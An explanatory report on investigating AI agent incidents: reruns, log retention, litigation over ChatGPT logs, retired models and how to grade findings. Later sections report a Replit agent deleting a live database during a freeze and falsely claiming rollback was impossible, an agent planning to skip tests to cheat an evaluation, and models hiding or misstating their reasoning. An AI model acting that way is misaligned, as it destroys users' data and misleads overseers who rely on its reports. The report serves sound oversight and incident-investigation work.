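No method described here meets the whole standard yet. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that neither DoVer nor Causal Agent Replay reports how well its restored runs match the originals. They haven't applied the standard themselves either. They designed an experiment with eight versions of the history and 288 starting points but haven't run it. They estimate that it could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points or more.

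### When the early error also changed the world

An early mistake often changes more than the conversation. Suppose that a week before the payment, the invoice agent copied the wrong number from the supplier's page into the payment tool as the supplier's account, and mentioned this in the conversation. To test whether that mistake caused the later one, the investigator edits the conversation to say that the agent saved the right number.

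The payment tool still contains the wrong account number. The agent now has a record of saving one number but finds another in its place. This mismatch never occurred in the real history, and the earlier mistake could not have caused it. The agent might stop and ask the bookkeeper, or assume that she had updated the account. The investigator can learn little from either reaction about what would have happened without the mistake.

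Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept this objection and respond by separating two questions. Editing only the history leaves the world unchanged, so it measures the direct effect of what the agent reads. This can be useful, but if the edited history contradicts the world, the result may not apply to any real situation. To measure the total effect of the mistake, the investigator has to restart the run from before the mistake or change the history and the world together.

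The changes an agent makes to its environment can greatly affect how well it does later. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the researchers restored a correct version of the program before each one, but 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work. Cleaning up only the conversation would have left the damaged program in place.

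Restarting from before the mistake is the more natural test, but it requires an older snapshot and a longer live run, during which unrelated differences are more likely to arise. If the investigator knows everything the mistake affected, it is quicker to correct all of it together, which in the invoice case would mean the conversation and the saved account.

The investigator can also test the conversation and the saved account separately. If correcting only the conversation lowered the rate of wrong payments from 40% to 35%, and correcting both lowered it to 2%, most of the effect would depend on the saved account. A rerun with only the account corrected would show whether the conversation mattered at all. If it didn't, starting a new conversation would not protect the firm's next payment to this supplier, because the wrong account number would still be in the payment tool.

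## What records are kept, for how long, and who can obtain them?

Every rerun in the invoice case must start from the September context, and the company that runs the model may hold the only complete copy. Companies commonly delete such copies after 30 days. The supplier's reminder came three weeks after the payment, so the firm may have had about nine days left to secure that copy.

### Current retention periods

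A retention period is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it. The main pages for consumers are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers business products and the API, the interface developers' programs use to call a model. The figures for OpenAI's API come from *API Data Retention and 30-Day Deletion* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. A dash means these pages give no separate period.

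| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | – |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (business accounts) | 72 hours |
| Logs of deleted memories | Up to 30 days | – | – |
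| API traffic | 30 days | Up to 30 days | – |
| Flagged chats | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | Longer if needed for security or to prevent abuse |
| Chats that human reviewers have read | – | – | Up to 3 years |
| Feedback and the data sent with it | – | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Zero-retention customers | Nothing by default | Nothing by default, except 30 days for the most capable models | – |

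The long retention periods are mostly for suspected misuse. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating the company's usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. For the last five of those years, an investigator could learn that the classifier had flagged something but not what it was. Records of an ordinary accident get no extension. The firm's request, "Please pay this one", doesn't violate the usage policy, so it would have expired on the normal schedule.

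Users can have a record kept longer by sending feedback. Anthropic keeps the data associated with a thumbs-down or a bug report for five years, so a complaint in the first month may preserve a conversation that would otherwise be deleted, though the company's staff may read it. Google also keeps feedback and the related conversations, but disconnects them from the user's account. This protects the user's privacy but makes it harder to find the conversation by looking up who had it.

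Other long-lived copies may also contain the conversation an investigator wants, with no practical way to identify it. With a user's permission, Anthropic may keep chats for training for up to five years in a form that no longer identifies the user. OpenAI's 30-day limit on keeping deleted chats doesn't apply to chats it has already separated from the user's account.

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. But according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since June 9, 2026, even these customers have to accept 30 days of storage if they use its Mythos-class models. Anthropic says it requires this because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If a customer reaches the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud service,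 that cloud company keeps the stored data, so an investigator has to know which route the agent used.

### The invoice case after 31 days and after six months

Suppose the firm's agent runs on terms like OpenAI's. The product saves conversations until someone deletes them, and the developer's software calls the model through an API with a 30-day retention limit. Suppose the bookkeeper, upset by the reminder, deletes the March preference that same day. The following records would be left, with time counted from the payment.

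| Record | After 31 days | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in the firm's account | Available | Available, unless someone deleted it or a company-wide limit has expired |
| Provider's copy of the request that led to the payment | Gone | Gone |
| Provider's log of the deleted March preference | May still exist | Gone |
| Developer's own trace | Depends on the developer's settings | Depends on the developer's settings |
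| Bank's record of the payment | Available | Available |

The bank's record proves where the money went, and the conversation shows what the bookkeeper asked for. The request sent to the model, which contains the page text and memories as the model received them, is the first record to be lost. If the developer kept no trace, the firm would have to guess how the bookkeeper's instructions led to the transfer.

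Deleting the conversation would make the failure harder to reconstruct. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, neither the user nor the company's support staff can restore a deleted chat, although the text may remain on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days. Archiving a chat also removes it from view but keeps it intact.

Files can disappear before the conversation that mentions them. In ChatGPT's Enterprise workspaces, some files not saved to the library can expire after 48 hours. If the bookkeeper had uploaded the invoice as a PDF, the firm could still have the agent's description of it a month later but not the document. By contrast, when ChatGPT uses an email from a connected mailbox in a conversation, the data it retains stays there until someone deletes the conversation, even if the user has disconnected the mailbox.

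Some providers also keep parts of the web pages an agent visited. Google's experimental Gemini Agent, which can operate a browser on Google's servers, collects screen captures and other page content during a task. Such a capture could settle what the supplier's page showed in September. The user can delete this data at any time, so someone tidying up their settings after an incident could easily delete it by mistake.

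### What developers should keep

Ezell and colleagues also propose a list of records, some to include in an incident report and others for the developer to keep and show to investigators on request, because they are often too sensitive to publish.

| Kind of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or only the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times and anonymized user and session numbers |
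| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation, the exact version, settings such as temperature | Change logs for training and for the surrounding software; in severe cases, secure access to the system itself |
| Tool information | What the tool is, what it lets the agent do, and what it collects about the user | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, which instructions the agent had for it, and whose login it used |

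"Every other component" can include a second model that checks the first model's answer and ordinary software that filters the input before either model receives it. Investigators can't tell from the main model's log alone that a filter failed. Ezell and colleagues also match each record to the causes it can reveal. User prompts can reveal causes in the circumstances of the task, and logs from the surrounding software can reveal causes in the system's design. Only the model's reasoning, its outputs and the data about times and versions can reveal causes in all three groups.

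Secure access could mean visits to the developer's premises or a special interface that lets investigators examine the model's internals. Ezell and colleagues cite the testing of OpenAI's o1 model by the British and American government institutes as an example of such cooperation. Users also hold some of the evidence, such as their browser settings and the permissions they gave the agent. Developers could ask them to share it voluntarily, as many software makers do after a crash.

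The companies' retention pages cover much less than this list. They mostly concern chats and files. Among records from other components, Anthropic's classifier scores are one of the few with a stated retention period. A company may well keep change logs for its own purposes, but an outsider can't count on it.

In the invoice case, the most valuable record might be the one showing whose login the agent used. If the agent paid through the bookkeeper's bank login, the bank's records may attribute the payment to her, and only the agent's log would show that she hadn't typed the account number herself.

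### The case against keeping everything

A complete log of someone's conversations may include details of their illnesses, debts and quarrels, and of the private affairs of people who never used the product, and other people may read it. In a proposed class action from September 2026, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegations are untested. Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers read some chats and advises them not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

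The objection to keeping logs is strong because the harm falls on everyone, while the benefit goes to the few who later have an incident to investigate. Most conversations never cause harm, and not keeping a log removes the risk that it will leak or that an employee, hacker or court will misuse it. Ezell and colleagues accept that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements will sometimes prevent companies from keeping or sharing what an investigation needs. Another obstacle they identify is that companies are unsure whether documenting an incident will make them liable for it.

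One reply is to redact the logs. This works well for names and addresses that have nothing to do with the failure, but sometimes the sensitive detail is the evidence, like the account number in the invoice case. It would be better there to replace each account number with its own code wherever it appears. An investigator could then see that the number in the payment matched the one on the web page and not the one on the invoice, without learning either number.

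Another option is to keep logs longer only where the risk is higher. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for agents that help with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's accounts, or handle material related to weapons. The invoice agent would clearly qualify. But risky uses tend to be private, so this approach keeps people's financial records longer than their requests for recipes. That still seems a reasonable trade-off for payments, since banks keep records of those anyway.

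The approach that keeps the least data is to delete records after a short default period, with a hold that stops the company from deleting the relevant ones once someone reports an incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend this as the general rule. They would also limit who can have a zero-retention agreement, since a hold can't preserve what the company never stored. Whether the records survive then depends on how quickly people notice the harm. The firm noticed after 21 days, but if the supplier had sent its reminders after six weeks, a 30-day default would already have erased the request. For agents that make payments, 90 days would be a more sensible minimum.

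Limits on access can also reduce the harm of keeping conversations. For the data it now requires from zero-retention customers, Anthropic says its staff can't read conversations by default, only a few approved reviewers can do so when there is a reason, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Such a log makes a bad decision to read someone's chats traceable, though it doesn't prevent one.

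### The New York Times and the 20 million logs

The largest dispute over AI logs so far is about copyright, but it has tested how well a company can preserve conversations and hand them over. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. They want ChatGPT's logs in order to show how often it reproduced their articles.

In the United States, a company facing a lawsuit must suspend its routine deletion of relevant records. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. The Times reminded OpenAI of this duty in a January 2024 letter, according to the News Plaintiffs' motion for sanctions (2026). A year later, the publishers complained to the court that OpenAI was still deleting conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang recounts in her *Order* (2025) that she at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or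 anonymize the chats of users who had requested deletion.

On May 13, 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that this included temporary chats and the API outputs of paying customers. Millions of people unconnected to the case had deleted chats believing the text would be gone within a month.

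OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that the small number of conversations it had deleted would hardly help the publishers' case, since it already had tens of billions of others, and that the order sacrificed users' privacy on the basis of speculation. Wang rejected this in a second *Order* (2025) three days later. OpenAI's argument about numbers is reasonable for estimating how often ChatGPT copies news articles, because a large sample can stand in for the missing chats. It fails for investigating an incident, because other conversations can't replace the one in which somebody was harmed.

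OpenAI later announced that its duty to keep newly deleted chats had ended on September 26, 2025. It said it would keep some data from April to September of that year under restricted access. A chat deleted that summer may therefore still exist, while one deleted a year later almost certainly doesn't.

The publishers asked for 120 million logs from December 2022 to November 2024 but agreed to start with the 20 million that OpenAI proposed. OpenAI removed identifying details, then objected to handing over all 20 million. In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of these private conversations had nothing to do with the claims about ChatGPT's outputs. In a letter to the court, the publishers called the privacy concern a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

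Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample that November. She refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI hadn't shown how disclosure would endanger users when the logs were de-identified and a protective order restricted their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. By then the court had also told OpenAI to give the same logs to a group of authors with a separate case, according to a December filing by OpenAI (2025).

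An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in the logs OpenAI delivered in December 2025. Wang estimated that this was over a thousand per conversation and said the data was unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

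### The dispute over deleted logs

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what it had deleted and withheld. Their motion, which is one side's account, alleges that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats and nearly all of its API logs after the Times sued, compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and continued the deletions after the May 2025 order. According to the motion, more than a million conversations chosen for the sample, about 5%, disappeared before OpenAI could produce them, and the company substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error.

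The motion also describes how OpenAI stores its logs. The company keeps them in searchable "30-day tables" and then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. In a 2025 declaration, an OpenAI engineer wrote that he knew of no earlier effort that had managed to pull individual records from the company's main offline storage. The publishers say that later testimony contradicts what OpenAI told the court about its ability to search, and that it had searched large sets of conversations all along. Whichever side is right, 30 days seems to matter even for logs that OpenAI keeps. Before then, finding a particular conversation is a database query, and afterwards it may be an engineering project. (This concerns the company's log archive. A user can still open a saved chat in the normal way.)

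OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It considers the disputed conduct routine in such cases, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

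The judge put off an earlier request for sanctions in March and doesn't seem to have ruled on the July motion yet. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers were also still waiting in early November for a ruling on whether any of the copyright claims can be decided without a trial. If the publishers get the sanctions they want, OpenAI won't be able to rely on the 20 million logs, and the jury will hear that it deleted billions of others. That would give AI companies a strong reason to start a litigation hold early, but it wouldn't recover the deleted conversations.

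### Who can get one person's conversation

Someone investigating a particular incident needs one complete record rather than the sample the publishers needed. The account holder has the easiest access. ChatGPT users can open their saved chats or request a data export, and people in the EU can ask any company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. These options are unlikely to produce the exact context of a particular request.

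In a company account, the employer may have more access than the employee who typed the messages. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI changed its business terms in May 2026 so that administrators can view, export and delete any conversation in their workspace. The same change allows OpenAI to keep deleted chats beyond 30 days if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve even temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance interface. The invoice firm should therefore start by having its administrator export everything before anyone deletes a chat.

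People harmed by someone else's use of an AI system have no such access. The supplier, for example, can't open the firm's account and would have to ask the firm or go to court. The estate of Suzanne Adams is in the same position. Her son killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The Associated Press reported that the estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her.

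The son had posted videos showing some of his conversations with ChatGPT, but he chose the excerpts, so they can't show what ChatGPT told him in the conversations he kept private. The estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full history. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. The privacy argument is weaker here than in the copyright case, because the request concerns one dead man's chats and not those of 20 million strangers. Still, a company can't hand a customer's conversations to anyone who claims to be a victim, and a court should decide who qualifies.

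Records can also change owners. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot reported that the attorneys general of 42 states objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The bid still needs the court's approval. The company says user data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of users under 18.

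The exception prevents the sale of children's most private conversations, but those are also the most likely to matter in a lawsuit over a child's death. A bankrupt company has little reason to pay to store data it can't sell. A family that may still bring a claim should ask the bankruptcy court to have the records preserved, because the buyer may not have them.

### What the law requires

The clearest duties to keep logs are in the EU's AI Act, but they haven't taken effect. They cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring and the safety components of certain regulated products. Four articles matter most:

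| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider keeps these logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them |
| 26 | The organization using the system does the same |
| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities and investigates them |

The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas of use and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

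Six months of logs would be much more useful than 30 days, but the logs may still leave out what an agent read. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which needn't include the full text of every context. A log could probably comply by recording that an agent had opened a web page, without recording the page's contents. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can also override the six-month minimum.

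Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that quickly repaired its product and then reported the incident could violate this rule. Providers generally have 15 days from learning of a serious incident to report it, 10 if someone has died, and 2 in some other cases, which limits the time for a careful reconstruction. They may send an incomplete report first, so it makes sense to copy the records immediately and leave the reruns for later.

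The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and the EU's code of practice sets out a way to meet them. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, required companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", along with an analysis of its root causes. The final code of July 2025 kept the duty to report the chain of events and has companies store what they gather about an incident for at least five years. That period covers only the documentation of known incidents, so if the logs expired before anyone noticed the harm, the company will have little to store.

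American state laws concentrate on reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws target catastrophic risks, and neither sets a period for keeping users' conversations. But since October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have required employers to keep data from automated hiring and personnel decisions for four years. A rejected job applicant in California may therefore have better evidence than a business that lost money through an AI agent's mistake.

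None of these laws would clearly help the invoice firm. Paying bills isn't among the AI Act's high-risk uses, and a €2,400 loss isn't catastrophic. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the agent's developer. A useful clause would require the developer to store the complete trace of every payment for a year, including the text of each page the agent read, and to stop all deletion on the day the firm reports a problem.

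## What cannot be recovered, and what can a partial record still show?

Suppose the firm had no such clause, the developer kept no trace, and the investigation starts six months after the payment. Much of the evidence is unavailable by then, and what the investigator should try next depends on why each piece is unavailable.

| Cause of the loss | Example | Could preparation have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
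| Never recorded | The text of the supplier's page as the agent received it | Yes, if the developer had saved every tool result |
| Overwritten | A memory entry that the software has since reworded | Yes, with a history of changes |
| Deleted | The provider's copy of the September request, after 30 days | Yes, if someone had exported it or asked for a hold in time |
| Held by someone else | The supplier's record of who edited its payment page | Partly: a contract can secure access, but otherwise it may take a court |
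| Recorded but impossible to rerun | A complete request to a model that the provider has retired | Only by the provider, unless the agent used an open-weight model that the firm could store itself |

When nobody recorded something, the investigator has to look for indirect evidence. A deleted or overwritten record may survive in a backup or an old export. Investigators can give up too early on records that someone else holds, when a letter to the supplier might be enough to get them. It also helps to note a conversation's ID number early, because OpenAI can use it to find the matching logs, as Ezell and colleagues point out.

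### Retired models

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. If the invoice agent had used that model, the firm could have rerun its September request until then. The request would now fail with an error, even if the firm had kept a complete copy of it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model retires. OpenAI gives at least six months for most models but may give only two weeks for previews. Lawsuits often take years, much longer than these minimum notice periods.

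Anthropic's model retirement dates apply only to the platforms it runs itself. Amazon Bedrock and the part of Google Cloud that Google manages have their own, so an investigator should check whether a model retired from Anthropic's API is still available there.

A company can stop offering a model and still keep its weights, the numbers that training produced. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this was more than any other AI lab had done.

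The promise doesn't give outsiders access. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. Paying users can still chat with it, and developers can apply to use it through the API. But *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such commitment for other models, because the cost grows with each model Anthropic keeps running. An investigator would have to persuade Anthropic to run the test on those models or ask a court to order it.

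OpenAI's retirement policy covers access and doesn't mention keeping weights. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but a small firm or a bereaved family presumably couldn't afford it. Google Cloud describes retired versions as "permanently deactivated", which doesn't make clear whether the weights still exist.

The question matters most for GPT-4o. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* that OpenAI was withdrawing the model from ChatGPT while several suits accused the company of causing wrongful deaths. The last dated versions leave the API on January 14, 2027. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article about the campaign to save the model, describes a coalition that asked OpenAI in July to publish the weights or at least promise not to delete them.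 OpenAI had not responded by October. Many of the campaigners miss the model as a companion or a tool, but a promise not to delete the weights would also benefit expert witnesses.

Even the API versions may not be the right ones to test. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o changed over time, and the API had no dated copies of it. Outsiders therefore can't test the overly agreeable version that OpenAI released in April 2025 and soon withdrew.

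### Changes that users don't see

An investigator who resends an old request to Google's Gemini API may get an answer from a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and since October 8 it has sent all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since December 1, it has done the same with requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. A failed request would show that the original model is gone, but a September request resent under the original name would get a normal-looking answer from the wrong model. If the reply includes a model version, the investigator can compare it with the log.

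Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. "gemini-flash-latest" has referred to Gemini 3.5 Flash since May 19, 2026, and before that it referred to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Google publishes the dates of these changes, so an investigator can still identify the model from a log that records only this name and a time.

Chatbot users have less information. In September 2025, people who had selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that another model was answering when they wrote about emotional or sensitive subjects. The head of ChatGPT then publicly explained that this was a safety measure, 量子位 reports. A screenshot showing the selected model therefore doesn't prove which model wrote the answer. Companies also run experiments on some users, so two people may get different software on the same day, and only the company knows which version each account had.

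The system prompt can also change without notice. In February 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone, adding an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation (Fortune, 2025). Users discovered the change because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company reversed it. If the prompt had been secret, users would have seen only answers with some sources missing. A company that stores its prompts like other software would still have the old wording and the date of the change, so an investigator should ask for them.

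Some serving conditions cannot be recovered, such as the mix of other customers' requests that affected the rounding. Providers have little reason to log this mix for each answer, and only they could have prevented the problem by running deterministic software. Sampling settings are also becoming harder to reproduce. The newest version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets a temperature, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

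If reruns on the original model sometimes select one account and sometimes the other, rounding or chance may have determined which one was paid, but no surviving record could confirm this.

### Hidden reasoning

Even a complete log may lack the model's reasoning text or contain only a summary of it. If the firm's computer holds an encrypted copy of the reasoning text, the evidence is intact, but only the provider can read it.

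An agent's written reasoning can be very revealing when it survives. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. But they also cite evidence that training a model not to express such plans can teach it to hide them while it continues to misbehave.

Models also leave influences out of their explanations without any such training. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". This pushed the models toward "A" on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

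In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to models that reason before answering. They slipped hints about the answer into questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

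A missing mention is thus much weaker evidence than a mention. Suppose an investigator considers it 50% likely that the March preference influenced the payment, and then finds reasoning text that doesn't refer to it. If the model mentions a real influence 25% of the time and never mentions one that had no effect, the updated probability is

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

The investigator has learned almost nothing from the fact that the text doesn't mention the preference. If it did, the probability that the preference made a difference would rise to 100% under the same assumptions. In practice the probability would be lower, because the text can also include a reason that made no difference.

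### Asking the system what went wrong

When no record of an agent's reasoning survives, the agent's own explanation may not be a reliable substitute. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. During a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with entries on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorized commands and panicked when its database queries came back empty.

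The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on July 19, in a post that the AI Incident Database quotes. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database and test the claim about the rollback by trying one. He could not check whether anything like panic had occurred, yet news reports repeated that explanation. Replit's own records might show which commands ran and what the queries returned, but not whether the agent panicked.

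Lemkin's questions probably influenced the agent's answers. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had the agent write a groveling apology letter to Replit's support staff. Lemkin also asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. After so many accusations, a confession is a likely continuation of the conversation, whether or not its details are true.

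The Stack reported that a Replit rollback reverses database changes and also resets the agent's conversation context. Anyone in Lemkin's position should therefore copy the conversation before rolling back.

If someone opens a new chat to ask a model about an earlier failure, the model may have nothing to base its answer on. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation in which ChatGPT, responding only to the user's accusation, apologized for giving advice about hiring a giraffe, although it had never given any.

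Returning to the original conversation is better, because the model then processes the old messages again, but its explanation can still be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the 1, which is how people learn to add in school but not how it had done the calculation.

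A chatbot also can't speak for the company that runs it. In January 2026, news outlets reported that Grok had "admitted" to failures in its safeguards against sexualized images and was fixing them. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that Grok was still producing such images five days later.

Sometimes a chatbot's account is partly right. After Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025, it told the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci that someone had changed its system prompt, and it supplied the supposed wording. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned against trusting this account. xAI did confirm a change to the prompt, but that doesn't show that Grok's wording was accurate. An investigator can treat such an answer as a lead and ask the company for the prompt.

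The firm could test an agent's explanation by copying the agent's state, asking one copy why it paid the wrong account, and asking another about a wrong payment that never happened. If the second copy also apologizes and offers a reason, the first copy's answer is weak evidence of what caused the error.

### Working with an incomplete record

A partial record can rule out explanations. If the supplier's website system shows that the account number ending in 7716 first appeared on the payment page in October, the page can't have caused a payment to that account in September. The investigator can conclude this without the agent's trace.

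This method goes wrong when an investigator mistakes a gap in the record for proof that nothing happened. A browser log without a visit to the supplier's site doesn't rule out the page as the source, because the agent could have read the number in a search preview that the log doesn't cover. To find such gaps, the investigator can check whether the log contains events known to have happened, such as opening the invoice. Clocks also need checking, because if someone edited the page on the day of the payment, a time zone error could reverse the order of events.

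When one part of the context is missing, the investigator can rerun the agent with several plausible versions of that part. Suppose the original model is still available, but the text of the September page is lost. The investigator writes three versions and runs the agent 100 times with each. The last column shows how likely each version is given the wrong payment, if all three seemed equally likely beforehand. The numbers are invented.

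| Possible text of the page | Payments to the account ending in 7716 | Probability of this version |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct account | 3 of 100 | 4% |
| Only the account ending in 7716 | 40 of 100 | 59% |
| Both accounts, with no note on which is current | 25 of 100 | 37% |

These probabilities follow from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each version's starting probability by how often it leads to the observed outcome:

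P(version | wrong payment) = P(version) × P(wrong payment | version) / sum of the same product over all versions

The answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the investigator had thought the page was 90% likely to show only the correct account, and 5% likely to show each of the other two versions, the results would be 45%, 34% and 21%. The correct page would then be the most likely version, even though the reruns are the same. It's therefore better to report the three error rates and let readers apply their own starting probabilities.

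The list may also omit the true text. Someone who knows the outcome can easily write a page that produces it, so it would be sensible to have a colleague who doesn't know the outcome write the versions. The method works best when every plausible version gives nearly the same result, because then the missing text probably doesn't matter.

An investigator can also replace a lost tool with a simulated one. In September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent with different file tools and scheduled the old version to shut down on October 5. The old agent rewrote a whole file to make an edit, while the new one replaces selected lines. If the old agent had dropped half a customer list while rewriting it, a rerun with the new tools might not repeat the mistake. Google's release notes still list the old tools and their inputs, so a programmer could build a substitute.

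The substitute may differ from the original tool in ways the notes don't describe, such as how it handles a very large file. If recorded calls survive, the investigator can send them to the substitute and compare its responses with the originals. Even if every response matches, the test covers only the kinds of calls in the record. A substitute that always works also won't reproduce failures that began with a timeout or an error message. The problem is worse for tools that return outside information, such as a web search, because the substitute has to invent the content.

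### How to word the findings

Investigators often have firm evidence for some parts of a case and only guesses about others. A report is easier to judge if it grades each claim separately, for example on this scale:

| Grade | When to use it | Claim in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Records from the time show it directly, and nothing credible contradicts them | The money went to the account ending in 7716, and the invoice listed the one ending in 2093 |
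| Supported | The evidence fits this claim clearly better than the alternatives, but part of the argument is inference | The agent took the number from the supplier's page |
| Possible | The claim fits the records, but the evidence doesn't favor it over the alternatives | The March preference sent the agent to that page |
| Unknown | The surviving records can't answer the question | Whether the August remark was still in the context |

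The first claim needs only the bank's record and the supplier's email. For the second, suppose the supplier's website history shows the number ending in 7716 on the page throughout September, the number appears nowhere in the firm's conversations or mailbox, and the payment tool had no saved account for this supplier. The page would then be the best explanation, but the claim would not be established, because no record shows the agent reading the page.

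The bookkeeper's March request is established if the conversation survives. Its influence on the payment is only possible, because she deleted the memory entry after the supplier's reminder and nobody can show that the software had used it in September. The agent's own explanation shouldn't raise that grade. If the provider has also retired the model, reruns with its replacement shouldn't raise it either, since the new model might respond to the preference differently.

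When the report lists something as unknown, it should name the missing record: "We don't know whether the August remark reached the model, because no log of compactions survives." Someone at the developer may then remember that the billing system stored the size of each request. If the sizes show a compaction just before the payment, the investigator could change the finding to "supported", because the agent probably no longer had the remark when it paid.
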